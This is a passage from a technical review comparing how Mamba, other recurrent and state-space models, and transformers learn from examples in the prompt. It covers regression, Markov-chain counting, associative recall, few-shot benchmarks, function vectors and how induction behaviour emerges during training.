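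But they did not learn a regression method that works for prompts of any length. With 127 examples, Mamba did worse than always answering 0, although the examples contained no noise and 20 of them are enough to determine w. The solution of Jiang and colleagues has a similar weakness. When N is large compared with d, the weights on the examples add up to about 1 at the training length. With four times as many examples and the same constants, they would add up to almost 1.9, and the estimate of w would be nearly twice as long as it should be. The full Mamba may fail for other reasons. It also doesn't always fail on longer prompts, since it kept improving at classification beyond the training length.

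Grazzi, Siems and colleagues looked directly for repeated steps in *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* (2024). They trained Mamba and a transformer, each with about 9.5 million parameters, on linear regression, sparse regression (where most entries of w are zero), small neural networks and decision trees. For linear regression, the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others. Both models came close to least squares, the standard exact method, when prompts stayed within the training length of 40 examples. S4 was far less accurate.

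To see how the prediction develops, Grazzi and colleagues passed the representation after each layer through the model's output layer, adjusting only the scale and offset. On the two linear tasks, the error fell by a roughly constant factor from layer to layer, as in an iterative method. But Mamba, with 24 layers, did better than 24 steps of gradient descent, even when gradient descent used the best step size for each prompt. This is partly because the largest input variance is 400 times the smallest, so 24 steps would remove only about 11% of the error in w in the slowest direction.

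The probe results therefore support gradual refinement, but not plain gradient descent. The pattern was less regular for decision trees, where the error stayed high for more than half of the layers. On linear regression prompts with 160 examples, Mamba reached a good solution in its middle layers, but the later layers made it worse.

### What the gate adds

A sum of yᵢxᵢ contains no information about some nonlinear functions. If the output is y = z³ − 3z, where z is the input's component in one direction and has a standard normal distribution, the average of yz is E[z⁴] − 3E[z²] = 3 − 3 = 0. The sum therefore does not point in that direction, however many examples a linear attention layer adds up. But the average of y³z is 324, so weighting each example by a nonlinear function of its output can reveal the direction.

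Mamba's selection gate can supply such a weight. *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* (Oh, Huang and Suzuki, 2025) analyses a simplified Mamba layer, whose gate depends on the output y, followed by a feed-forward layer. The inputs have d dimensions, but the relevant direction always lies within the same r of them. The model learns during training to concentrate on these r dimensions, then uses the examples in each prompt to identify the direction for that prompt.

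They prove that a prompt length growing as r³ is enough, or r⁶ if the function is even, up to logarithmic factors. A comparable result for linear transformers requires an exponent that grows with the degree of the polynomial. The analysis assumes a particular two-stage training procedure, a gate that forgets almost nothing, and training prompts whose length grows at least as d⁸. Their experiments used 32 dimensions, for which d⁸ is about a trillion, and prompts with 64 examples.

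The experiments used ordinary deep models and broadly agree with the theory. Mamba and a transformer performed similarly, and both beat a standard kernel method, even when that method received only the relevant dimensions. With training prompts of 16 examples, the transformer became much worse but Mamba did not. Oh and colleagues interpret this as evidence that Mamba needs less training data. But they tested prompts of up to 40 examples, so the transformer's difficulty with unfamiliar lengths may also have contributed.

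A gate can also help a model ignore misleading examples. Li and colleagues (2025) proved guarantees for Mamba on classification prompts with such outliers, and Oh and colleagues note that forgetting can be useful on these prompts. Park and colleagues tested the idea on regression and found that Mamba was more accurate than a transformer when a single fixed pair replaced 90% of the examples in prompts with 512 positions. The transformer was more accurate when randomly generated outliers replaced half of the examples in shorter prompts. A gate that depends on the current token can easily detect a fixed outlier, which fits the first result. But S4, which has no input-dependent gate, also performed well when the outliers were identical, so the gate can't fully explain that result.

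### Counting transitions in a Markov chain

Language consists of discrete tokens, and a simple model of it is a Markov chain of order k, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the last k tokens. In *From Markov to Laplace*, Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) trained small models on chains whose probabilities they drew at random for every sequence, so the model has to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself.

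The best predictor counts. Let n be the number of times that the current context has occurred before, and nⱼ the number of times that token j followed it. For two symbols, the best estimate of the probability that j comes next is

(nⱼ + β) / (n + 2β)

This is the add-constant, or Laplacian, estimator. The constant β (unrelated to the β of the delta rule) comes from the distribution of the random probabilities and equals 1 if they are uniform. The estimator is the Bayesian prediction for this source, so a model that reaches the lowest training loss must reproduce it.

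Take the sequence 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 from a chain of order one. Its transitions are:

| Previous token | Followed by 0 | Followed by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 3 times |

The sequence ends in 0, so the first row applies. Adding 1 to each count gives 1 and 3, so the next symbol is 1 with estimated probability ¾. Without the added constant, the estimate would be 100% after only two observations.

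A single Mamba layer learned to match this estimator closely. A one-layer transformer failed, and a two-layer transformer matched it less precisely. Bondaschi and colleagues also constructed a simplified Mamba layer that computes the estimator exactly for any first-order chain. Like the recall circuit that Koren and colleagues built by hand, it stores each token under the previous token's key. With one-hot vectors, its state is the table above. Adding up different values stored under one key causes errors in recall, but here the sum gives the counts used for prediction. The delta rule would tend to replace old transitions with recent ones, unless its step size shrank as the counts grew.

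As in recall, a layer without decay needs the convolution to capture token order. The sequences 0 0 1 1 0 and 0 1 0 1 0 both contain three 0s and two 1s, but the correct probability that the next token is 1 is ½ after the first and ¾ after the second. In experiments with one-layer models, the full Mamba failed without its convolution, while a version with the convolution but without the output gate and nonlinear functions succeeded. In these models, a chain of order k required a convolution over k + 1 tokens. On ordinary text, removing the convolution from a small Mamba-2 raised its perplexity from 27.6 to 30.7, but the effect was smaller in deeper models.

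Every transition in these chains counts equally, so the selection gate was of little use, and the trained models hardly let the state decay. Bondaschi and colleagues therefore added a third symbol that marked a switch to new transition probabilities. Mamba learned to clear its state at this symbol and to retain everything otherwise, which is the best strategy.

One could also describe the counting as gradient descent. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the one-hot vectors of the previous and next tokens, the sum of outer products xᵢyᵢᵀ in a gradient step is the table of counts. But the Bayesian account explains why the model adds β and divides by the total, and the gradient view doesn't. A match with a gradient step is therefore weak evidence that gradient descent explains what a model computes.

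### Parity and retrieval

Park and colleagues compared Mamba, S4 and transformers of similar size on a wider range of tasks, training a separate model for each task, mostly for 500,000 steps. Mamba was about as good as the transformer at linear regression, sparse regression and learning small neural networks. A version of Mamba with S4's fixed recurrence was nearly as good at linear regression, so Mamba's advantage over S4 on that task came mostly from other parts of the architecture, such as the output gate. Mamba's input-dependent selection mattered more for learning neural networks and decision trees.

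Mamba's clearest advantage was in sparse parity. Each input is a list of ten entries, all either 1 or −1, and the output is the product of two entries whose positions change from prompt to prompt. A two-layer Mamba learned the task, as did the version with the fixed recurrence. Transformers did no better than guessing, even with 24 layers and a million training steps.

By contrast, a transformer did better than Mamba at recalling 32 pairs of random 20-dimensional vectors. For unit vectors, Mamba's squared error was 0.15 with 16 queries and a width of 128, while the transformer's was below 0.0001. Unlike the tokens in ordinary MQAR, the vectors are new in every prompt, so the model cannot learn convenient representations for them in advance.

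The hybrid MambaFormer overcame both weaknesses, learning sparse parity about as quickly as Mamba and recalling vectors about as accurately as the transformer. It replaces a transformer's feed-forward layers with Mamba layers and adds another Mamba layer at the start, which removes the need for position encodings. A transformer with only the initial Mamba layer added also learned parity efficiently. Park and colleagues suspect that the convolution in that layer is important, but they did not isolate its effect.

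### Running summaries and stored examples

Many of these results depend on how much of the prompt a predictor has to keep. For linear regression, it can discard each example after updating running totals for yx and for every product of two input entries. In 20 dimensions, there are 20 + 210 = 230 totals, however long the prompt is. For parity, it can keep even less, just a list of the pairs of entries that still fit the examples. No such summary exists for random key-value pairs.

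| Task | What a predictor must keep | Mamba compared with a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, 20 dimensions | 230 running totals | about equal |
| Sparse parity, two of ten entries | 45 yes-or-no marks | succeeds where the transformer fails |
| Markov chain of order one, two symbols | 4 counts | closer to the best estimate, with fewer layers |
| Recall of 32 pairs of vectors | 1,280 numbers | much worse |
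| Decision tree | the examples, or every tree that fits them | somewhat worse |

The distinction predicts Mamba's record quite well, but it is a matter of degree, since Mamba recalled as well as the transformers in Lee and colleagues' small task, where the pairs easily fitted into its state. Learning a Markov chain changes from one kind of task to the other as the chain's order, k, rises. Bondaschi and colleagues prove that for two symbols, any recurrent model's memory must grow in proportion to 2ᵏ to match the estimator, because each of the 2ᵏ contexts needs its own counts.

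Small neural networks fit the distinction less well. Those in the experiments had 2,100 weights, far more than 100 examples can determine, so the best predictor might need all the examples. Mamba still performed about as well as the transformer. Perhaps both models approximated the networks with simpler functions that require only a short summary of the examples.

The distinction also cannot explain failures on tasks that need little memory. The LSTM did poorly at regression in 20 dimensions, S4 did worse than Mamba, and transformers failed at parity although they keep every token.

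Formal languages are an intermediate case. Akyürek and colleagues (2024) created RegBench, in which each prompt contains strings from a new random automaton, a small machine that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move. The model has to continue with a token that the automaton allows. An automaton has a short description, but inferring it may require comparing many stretches of text. Akyürek and colleagues found that transformers did clearly better than recurrent models. Park and colleagues repeated the comparison with different amounts of training:

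| Model | Accuracy after 15 passes | After 120 passes |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 51.0% | 73.5% |
| Mamba | 69.4% | 87.8% |
| Transformer | 92.6% | 98.9% |
| MambaFormer | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The transformer's score after 15 passes comes from Akyürek and colleagues. Mamba's deficit shrank from 23 to 11 percentage points with longer training, so a large part of it was not due to a fixed memory limit. The hybrid's score needs some caution. Its reported perplexity of 1.01 would mean it gave nearly all the probability to the correct next token every time, even though the automata choose at random among the tokens they allow.

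## Few-shot prompting and function vectors in recurrent language models

The models that learned regressions and Markov chains from context were trained on thousands of prompts of the same kind. Transformers trained on ordinary text can often perform a task after seeing a few examples, even without such training, and so can recurrent language models. Recurrent models gain about as much as transformers from examples of simple tasks that draw on stored knowledge, such as naming a country's capital. They tend to gain less on tasks that require judging a passage and answering with a prescribed label.

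### Matched models in 2024

Released models differ in their training data as well as their architecture, so comparisons between them can mislead. Waleffe and colleagues avoided this problem by training a transformer, a Mamba and a Mamba-2, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens. On five common tests of knowledge and common sense, the three models averaged 67.9%, 68.1% and 68.6%. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the result depended on the format:

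| Model | Answer by letter, no examples | Answer by letter, five examples | Options not shown, no examples | Options not shown, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 38.3% | 46.3% | 37.3% | 39.2% |
| Mamba | 28.6% | 28.0% | 38.3% | 39.3% |
| Mamba-2 | 28.9% | 29.2% | 37.7% | 38.2% |

In the standard format, where models answer by letter, five examples raised the transformer's score by 8 points but left both Mambas close to the 25% expected from guessing. When the prompt contained only the question and the evaluation compared the probabilities of the four answer texts, the Mambas did as well as the transformer, so a lack of knowledge does not explain their low scores in the letter format.

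Waleffe and colleagues suspect that pure SSMs have trouble routing information about each option into a single letter, a job that Bick and colleagues later attributed to gather and aggregate heads. But the letters are not the whole difficulty, because the Mambas did badly whenever the prompt listed the options, even in a third format that scores the full text of each answer instead of its letter. With five examples, the transformer reached 46.6% in this format, Mamba 29.2% and Mamba-2 30.7%.

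More training removed most of the gap. After 3.5 trillion tokens, with larger batches and a higher learning rate, Mamba-2 scored 48.7% with five examples and the transformer 50.1%. The examples still helped Mamba-2 less, adding 1.5 points compared with 4.4 for the transformer. Waleffe and colleagues take a gain this small as further evidence that transformers may be better at in-context learning. (Their text attributes it to their hybrid model, but in their tables it belongs to the pure Mamba-2.)

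However, the gain from examples is an ambiguous measure, because a model that already handles a format has less to learn from examples of it. Without examples, Mamba-2 was already ahead of the transformer, at 47.3% against 45.7%. The hybrid had the highest score, 53.6%, but gained only 2.1 points, although it contains attention layers.

Waleffe and colleagues also count their phone-book test as in-context learning, because the prompt shows two solved lookups before the final question. The Mamba models began to make errors at about 500 tokens, and longer training did not help Mamba-2. Their wrong answers generally shared several digits with the correct number, in the right places, so the models were evidently doing the right task but failing at exact retrieval. The hybrid, with four attention layers out of 56, succeeded, and a version trained on longer texts found every number in phone books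 of more than 150,000 tokens.

### Plausible answers in the wrong format

*Jamba* (2024), the paper that introduced AI21 Labs' hybrid model, describes a failure that looks more like a problem with learning from examples. Its developers trained a transformer, a Mamba and a hybrid, each with 1.3 billion parameters, on 250 billion tokens. The pure Mamba did much worse on three tests:

| Model | Film reviews (IMDB) | Questions in a dialogue (QuAC) | Questions about stories (NarrativeQA) |
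|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 84.1 | 27.9 | 45.8 |
| Mamba | 48.8 | 20.2 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 90.9 | 26.6 | 43.7 |

The film-review examples used only the labels "Positive" and "Negative", but Mamba often answered "Very Good", "Funny" or "3/10". These are reasonable descriptions of a review, so the model had inferred the task of giving an opinion but not the set of permitted labels.

The developers conjectured that Mamba has difficulty learning in context because it has no attention, and linked this to induction heads. In the hybrid, they found 12 attention heads that attended from the final colon of the prompt to the labels in the examples. These heads match the definition of an induction head because each label follows an earlier colon. Copying from these positions would restrict the model's output to the permitted labels, but would not determine which label fits the new review.

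The evidence does not fully support the conjecture, because the developers visualised the heads but did not remove them to test whether the hybrid's success depends on them. Wang, Ge and colleagues traced an induction circuit in a Mamba a tenth of this size, so Mamba does not lack induction altogether. The pure Mamba also matched the transformer on other few-shot tests. With ten examples, it scored 62.6 to the transformer's 62.4 on choosing the continuation of a passage, and with five examples, both models scored 14.5 on factual questions. Mamba may be able to use examples but copy labels less reliably than a transformer.

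### Later comparisons

More recent comparisons with matched training mostly measure retrieval from the prompt, not few-shot learning. In *MesaNet* (2025), transformers trained on 50 billion tokens averaged 43% to 52% on a set of recall benchmarks, depending on the setting, while Gated DeltaNet, which has a better update rule than Mamba, still averaged only 28% to 40%.

Hybrids have done better. *M²RNN* (2026) introduces a recurrent layer with a nonlinear update and a matrix as its state. A hybrid with this layer beat a transformer at retrieval from real documents by 12.3 points at 410 million parameters and by 10.1 points at 7 billion (1 billion active per token). Among the models without attention, Gated DeltaNet did best, which the researchers attribute to its state being three times as large.

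These results don't show which model learns tasks better from examples, since a model can be worse at finding a detail in a document but equally good at recognising a task. For example, Park and colleagues tested a transformer and Mamba on the artificial text of Xie and colleagues, where each prompt follows one of several hidden concepts. The transformer had lower perplexity, but Mamba completed the few-shot prompts more accurately.

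### Similar scores on 33 tasks

In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2026) compared pretrained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on ordinary few-shot tasks and then examined their internals. The models were three transformers, the original Mamba, Mamba-2, and two hybrids, Zamba2 and Hymba. Unlike Zamba2, Hymba runs attention and Mamba in parallel in every layer and averages their outputs.

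Seventeen of the 33 tasks draw on stored knowledge, such as capitals, antonyms and translations. The other 16 require the model to judge a text in the prompt, for instance whether it contains hate speech or whether two sentences mean the same. The scores are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each possible answer and then averages over the answers:

| Model | Stored knowledge: no examples | 16 correct examples | 16 wrong examples | Text in the prompt: no examples | 16 correct examples |
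|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (transformer) | 24.8 | 68.0 | 6.6 | 33.8 | 48.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (transformer) | 36.1 | 69.6 | 14.7 | 27.7 | 38.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B (transformer) | 24.2 | 72.7 | 18.7 | 28.7 | 37.9 |
| Hymba-1.5B (hybrid) | 23.1 | 60.4 | 8.6 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| Zamba2-1.2B (hybrid) | 25.0 | 62.6 | 13.1 | 34.5 | 35.0 |
| Mamba-1.4B | 13.9 | 62.4 | 20.9 | 34.6 | 36.4 |
| Mamba2-1.3B | 20.5 | 60.7 | 18.7 | 34.1 | 34.5 |

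On the knowledge tasks, 16 correct examples raised Mamba's score by 49 points and Mamba-2's by 40, compared with 34 to 49 for the transformers. In-context learning on tasks of this kind can therefore clearly emerge in an SSM trained only on text, a question *Jamba* had left open.

The recurrent models gained little on the second group of tasks, but so did Zamba2, which has attention. All the scores on these tasks are low. On a balanced task with two labels, a model that always gave the same answer would score about 33, so Mamba-2's 34.5 does not suggest that it learned much from the correct examples.

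Wang, Tse and Zhu therefore ran a test in which stored knowledge cannot help. They changed the labels consistently, for example by labeling every hateful text "non-hate", and expected the model to follow the new rule. With 16 examples, the score rose from 35.2 to 42.4 for Mamba, from 35.8 to 40.3 for Mamba-2 and from 38.5 to 44.4 for Llama. All seven models improved, so the recurrent ones can learn an association that contradicts their training.

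They conclude that the architectures behave similarly, including when some examples are wrong, but their scores suggest a difference when all the examples are wrong. On the knowledge tasks, every model with attention scored 5 to 21 points lower with all-wrong examples than with no examples. Mamba-2 lost only 2 points, and Mamba gained 7. Models with attention may follow the answers in the prompt more closely, while Mamba may use even wrong examples mainly as a hint about what sort of answer to give. Mamba also had the lowest score without examples, so it had more room to improve.

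Results also depend on the scoring method. Wang, Tse and Zhu compared only the permitted answers and took the one whose first token had the highest score, so a model could not lose points for answering "Very Good" instead of "Positive". The *Jamba* comparison did penalise this error. A recurrent model can therefore appear equal to a transformer under one method and much worse under the other, even if it has learned the same things from the examples.

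### How to extract and test a function vector

Equal scores can also come from different internal mechanisms. To compare these, Wang, Tse and Zhu looked for function vectors, internal activations that make a model perform a task without any examples. Todd and colleagues developed the method for transformers. Take the task of naming a country's capital, with prompts that list ten countries and their capitals and end with another country. The procedure has four steps:

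1. Run the model on many such prompts and average each head's output at the last token. The parts that depend on the particular countries mostly cancel out, while the part that represents the task remains.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1 and measure how far the score of the correct answer rises. Heads with the largest effect rank highest.
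3. Give the model a country without any examples, and add the averages from step 1 to the outputs of the highest-ranked heads. This is called steering. If the model now gives the capital, the added vectors are enough to specify the task.
4. Return to prompts with examples and replace the outputs of the same heads with an average over all tasks of the same group. This is called mean ablation, and it removes what is specific to the task. If accuracy falls, the model needed those heads.

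In symbols, with n prompts pᵢ for the task, the average output of head h and its effect on a shuffled prompt p̃ are

āₕ = (1/n) Σᵢ aₕ(pᵢ)

effect of h = f(p̃ with aₕ replaced by āₕ) − f(p̃)

where f is the model's score for the correct answer. Wang, Tse and Zhu averaged this effect over prompts and tasks, then steered and ablated the top 2% to 20% of heads. As a control, they did the same with random heads from outside the top 20%.

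For the recurrent models, they used Mamba-2's own heads but treated each layer of the original Mamba as a single head, so a Mamba "head" is a much larger part of the model than a head in Mamba-2 or a transformer.

### Where the function vectors are

On the knowledge tasks, steering clearly improved the performance of the transformers, the hybrids and the original Mamba. Its effect on Mamba was strongest in the middle layers. A model without attention can thus contain vectors that specify a task, so other components can also perform the role that some theories assign to attention heads.

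Steering hardly changed Mamba-2's accuracy, but ablating the same heads reduced it about as much as it did in the other models. Wang, Tse and Zhu infer that Mamba-2 uses these heads for something other than retrieving the task, and speculate that its few-shot learning relies on a different mechanism. If so, Mamba and Mamba-2 score nearly the same on the knowledge tasks while using different mechanisms.

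They suggest that each Mamba-2 head has too few dimensions to capture much about a task. But the result could also mean that Mamba-2 uses the same mechanism and spreads its function vectors over more heads. Small heads cannot be the full explanation, since attention heads are also small parts of a layer and steering them works. The ablation shows that Mamba-2 depends on the selected heads, but it doesn't show what those heads do.

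In both hybrids, most of the important heads were in the attention layers, as other researchers found for retrieval. Steering only the attention heads produced much of the improvement, while steering only the recurrent heads produced little. In Hymba, however, steering both worked better than steering attention alone, and removing the Mamba head in the first layer hurt performance on the knowledge tasks more than removing any other head. That head may be essential because it prepares the input for later layers, even if it doesn't represent the task itself.

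For tasks about a text in the prompt, steering had weaker and less regular effects. Steering the recurrent heads lowered the score of both hybrids. Wang, Tse and Zhu conclude that function vectors are not central to such tasks. But most of the models had little improvement to transfer, because the examples themselves had raised the score by 10 points or less. Qwen is the strongest evidence for their conclusion, because it gained 15 points from examples on these tasks but steering made it worse.

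They also checked whether the two groups of tasks use the same heads. The top 20% of heads for each group overlapped by 19% to 33%, depending on the model. Two random selections of this size would overlap by 20% on average, so the overlap is mostly close to chance. For smaller selections, it was often above chance. Mamba seems to be an exception because its top 4% overlapped completely, but this selection contains only one layer. Of the nine layers in its top 20%, three were the same.

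The results fit better with a theory that few-shot learning has several mechanisms than with one that ties it to a single type of head. But the models had different training data, so the results are not a controlled test of architecture. Wang, Tse and Zhu note that even Qwen and Llama, two transformers with similar attention layers, differed somewhat internally. They did not examine induction heads.

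### Position preferences without attention heads

*Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry et al., 2026) tested four transformers and three models it classes as state-space or recurrent (a small Mamba, Falcon-Mamba and RecurrentGemma) on the behaviour most closely associated with induction heads. RecurrentGemma combines recurrence with attention, so only the two Mamba models show what happens without attention.

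Each prompt repeats one token A several times, with a different run of random tokens after each occurrence, and ends with A. If X followed A the first time, Y the second and Z the third, a model performing induction should raise the probability of all three. The researchers averaged over thousands of random prompts, so any preference for X over Z must come from position rather than the tokens themselves.

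All seven models favoured the tokens that had followed A, but they differed in which occurrence they preferred. Mistral, a transformer, favoured late occurrences, Falcon-Mamba favoured early ones, and RecurrentGemma favoured both ends over the middle. The transformers did not differ consistently from the other models. One suggested cause of a preference for early tokens is the attention sink, the tendency of attention heads to put spare weight on the start of a text. Falcon-Mamba has this preference even though it does not use attention.

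In the transformers, Bajaj and colleagues removed the 1, 10, 50 or 100 heads that behaved most like induction heads. In 13 of 16 comparisons, this reduced the probability of the tokens after A more than removing the same number of random heads did. The effect was largest in Llama, where removing 100 induction heads lowered the average probability by 0.00022, roughly a quarter of its original value. Removing random heads left it almost unchanged. Induction heads are therefore partly responsible for the copying. The evidence that they also cause the position preferences is less direct, because the comparison measures the average probability and not how it varies with position.

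For the recurrent models, the researchers ranked channels by how strongly a small change in each would affect the probability of the correct token. The table gives the reduction in that probability after they removed the highest-ranked channels or the same number of random ones. A negative number means that the probability rose:

| Model | 1% removed: ranked / random | 5% removed: ranked / random | 10% removed: ranked / random |
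|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 68% / −92% | 98% / 6% | 94% / 58% |
| Falcon-Mamba | 11% / 36% | 93% / 11% | 90% / 39% |
| RecurrentGemma | −17% / 10% | 68% / 43% | 97% / 59% |

A small share of the channels thus has a large influence on copying. Bajaj and colleagues call these channels functionally analogous to induction heads, though they stress that the two are not exact equivalents. However, they identified the channels only by how much each affects the answer, whereas they identified the transformer heads by what they do, so a channel could rank highly because it supports predictions in general.

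Their second experiment is closer to few-shot prompting, where the same cue, such as a colon, precedes every label and the model has to select the right one. The prompt contained five triples of a context token, the shared token A and a target, with 200 random tokens between them. It ended with one of the context tokens followed by A. The model cannot identify the target by matching A alone, because A occurs in all five triples.

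The transformers and RecurrentGemma usually gave the correct target the highest probability. Mamba and Falcon-Mamba had resembled the transformers in the first experiment, but they were less reliable at this harder selection. They had particular trouble with triples near the end of the prompt. This suggests that the main cause was not old entries fading from the state, since the most recent triples should then have been the easiest.

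## How recall and in-context learning appear during training

Olsson and colleagues argue, partly from timing, that induction heads cause most in-context learning. The heads form early in training, just as the in-context learning score improves abruptly and the loss curve has a visible bump. Their account combines three claims that could be true separately: in-context learning appears, it appears abruptly, and induction causes it. Evidence from recurrent models supports the first claim well and the second in many cases. The evidence for the third is much weaker, because the loss can drop suddenly for other reasons and recall can also develop gradually.

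### When induction heads form in transformers

A few training settings are enough to predict when the transition will occur. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small transformers on 1 billion tokens of web text and tracked how strongly their heads attended to the token after an earlier match. They also examined released models with up to 7 billion parameters. The number of updates before induction heads emerged closely followed

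U = 573,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences in each update and C is their length in tokens. For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens of text. For 512 sequences, it gives fewer than 800 updates but more than 400 million tokens. Model size made no significant difference. The models' accuracy at recalling repeated tokens also rose abruptly, slightly later than the attention to them.

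Whether induction heads form at all depends on the data. Aoyama and colleagues generated text from real word-pair statistics and controlled two quantities. The first, f, is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token. The second, r, is the probability that such a token has the same successor as before. Induction heads formed roughly when r exceeded

0.156 × f^(−0.378)

This threshold is about 37% if 10% of tokens are repeats and about 89% if only 1% are. These values come from a fitted curve, and in the actual runs with 10% repeats, a probability of 30% was enough. When models were trained on ordinary web text, no induction heads formed with sequences of 16 tokens or fewer, probably because such short sequences contain too few repetitions.

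Muşat and colleagues analysed the transition mathematically in a simplified two-layer transformer that has to label an item from a list of item–label pairs. They proved that if all weights start at zero, training can change them in only 19 independent ways. In their experiments, three of these grew large, one each for the linking, matching and copying in an induction head. When they allowed only these three to change, the loss dropped in nearly the same way, but slightly sooner. The induction head therefore causes the drop in this small model. A sudden drop is expected because none of the three parts helps much until the others are in place.

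The two studies' results on sequence length seem to conflict. In the simplified transformer, the time until the induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, but on web text, longer sequences made the transition happen earlier. Aoyama and colleagues explain a similar conflict with another study of recall by distinguishing three effects of length. More tokens between a key and its query make retrieval harder, but longer sequences of natural text also contain more repetitions and provide more training tokens per update. A pure recall task isolates the effect of distance, while the other two effects seem to dominate in natural text.

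### Learning rates and rankings

The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, can determine whether a recurrent model learns recall at all. In more than 3,000 training runs, Okpekpe and Orvieto found that transformers learned MQAR over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and the convolution-based Hyena scored near zero at most learning rates but almost perfectly within a narrow band.

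The learning rates tried in *Zoology* could all fall outside that band. With a finer search, a two-layer Mamba solved MQAR on sequences much longer than its width, although earlier results had suggested that the width must roughly equal the sequence length.

Boesch and Wee found similar sensitivity with 32 pairs and a state of 1,024 entries. They compared the official version of Mamba-2 with a gated delta-rule layer, both with a short convolution, over five runs at each learning rate:

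| Learning rate | Mamba-2 | Gated delta-rule layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 87% | 97% |
| 0.003 | 96% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 61% | 33% |

At a learning rate of 0.001, the delta-rule layer leads by 10 percentage points, but at 0.01 it trails by 28. A ranking based on one learning rate, or on a few widely spaced ones, can therefore reflect the choice of learning rate more than the architecture.

This weakens earlier rankings on MQAR but doesn't make all the architectures equal. Even after tuning, Hyena needed much more width than attention. Transformers also have the practical advantage of needing less careful tuning. Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude that the two kinds of model differ mainly in how they train, not in what they can express. That fits the failures that better tuning reversed, but it is too strong as a general claim because a fixed-size state limits how much a model can recall.

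### Width, depth and decay

The same experiments showed that the two kinds of model benefit from different kinds of growth. A one-layer transformer failed at MQAR at every width up to 2,048, but with two layers even the narrowest one succeeded. Recurrent models improved with width and could solve the task with one layer. Okpekpe and Orvieto found the same pattern when models had to copy a string:

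| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

They attribute the advantage of width to a larger state, which has to compress the text less. But a Mamba's total state grows with the number of layers as well as the width, and the 24-layer model has about 45% more state than the wide one that succeeded, so total state size can't explain the difference. Either the size of each layer's state matters for copying, or the wide model is easier to train.

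Decay is one possible cause of the training difficulty. In Mamba, the decay factors that weaken an early token's influence also weaken the gradient through which the model learns to use that token. If each factor is 0.9, their product after 100 tokens is about 0.00003, so almost none of the gradient remains. DeltaNet has no such decay, and it was the only newer recurrent model in these experiments that trained well across as wide a range of learning rates as the transformer. This result is consistent with the explanation, but DeltaNet also differs from Mamba in other ways, and Okpekpe and Orvieto present the explanation only as a hypothesis.

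Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024) had earlier changed the decay directly in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*. They noticed that Mamba layers that failed to copy used only recent tokens, and that some layers in pretrained Mambas behaved much like linear attention. They chose the starting weights of new models to imitate this attention-like behavior. They set the decay so that the state lost almost nothing from one token to the next, and made the queries and keys similar so that related tokens would match from the start. Training could still change all of these weights.

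With this initialization, a four-layer Mamba trained on strings of 50 characters learned within a few hundred steps to copy strings twice as long with reasonable accuracy. Earlier work had needed tens of thousands of steps. In tests of the separate changes, only slowing the decay had a large effect on the original Mamba. Mamba-2 also benefited from the matched queries and keys, and benefited more when its short convolution initially passed on only the current token. The original models therefore had enough capacity to store the strings, but did not learn to do so when trained from the usual starting weights.

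A model that learned to copy may not have learned induction. Trockman and colleagues explain their method by assuming that earlier layers encode each token's position, so that a later layer can find the next character by its place in the string. Such a model would copy by counting positions, without matching any token to an earlier occurrence.

### A bump without recall

Okpekpe and Orvieto also tracked the loss and accuracy of one-layer models during training on MQAR with 16 pairs. The attention model's loss dropped suddenly, as in a transformer that forms induction heads, but its accuracy hardly changed. Hyena's loss and accuracy both improved gradually, and it learned the task perfectly. Mamba also solved the task. In the text, Okpekpe and Orvieto report a significant bump in its loss, but in a figure caption they describe its learning as smooth.

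A bump is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for recall. Okpekpe and Orvieto suggest that the one-layer transformer starts to form an induction head but lacks the second layer needed to use it. A simpler explanation is that the model may first learn only that the answer is one of the 16 values in the prompt. Its loss would then fall from about 9.0 nats, the result of spreading probability evenly over 8,192 tokens, to about 2.8 nats, while accuracy would rise only to 6%. The loss can therefore fall by more than two thirds before the model links any key to its value. Okpekpe and Orvieto did not test either explanation.

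The same caution applies to the GRU that went through a transition on a text with two surnames, since it could solve that task without induction. In both cases, the bump shows that the model learned something useful fairly quickly. To identify what it learned, researchers would have to examine the model's internals or test it on prompts where the possible mechanisms would produce different outputs.

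### An interference wall and how training overcomes it

Some failures persist even when a model has enough capacity and a suitable learning rate. Boesch and Wee gave two-layer models four key-value pairs, then a series of distracting tokens in the same format, then a query about one of the pairs. In sequences of 64, 128 and 256 tokens, three kinds of recurrent model scored between 1.4% and 2.3% in all 45 runs, no better than guessing, while a model with attention scored 100% every time. One of the three used the gated delta-rule layer with a convolution. A single layer of this kind had recalled 98% of values from 32 pairs without distractors.

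Boesch and Wee call this an interference wall. They suggest that the distractors overwrite the stored pairs, and that a single answer at the end of each sequence gives the model too little feedback to learn to ignore them. To test whether training could overcome the problem, they varied the distance between the pairs and the query at random, from zero up to the full length. They still tested at the full distance. The table counts how many of ten runs on 64-token sequences reached more than 80% accuracy:

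| Training of the delta-rule model | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Full distance only, four queries per sequence | 1 |
| Varied distance, one query | 7 |
| Varied distance, four queries | 6 |
| Varied distance, four queries, reading only left to right | 5 |

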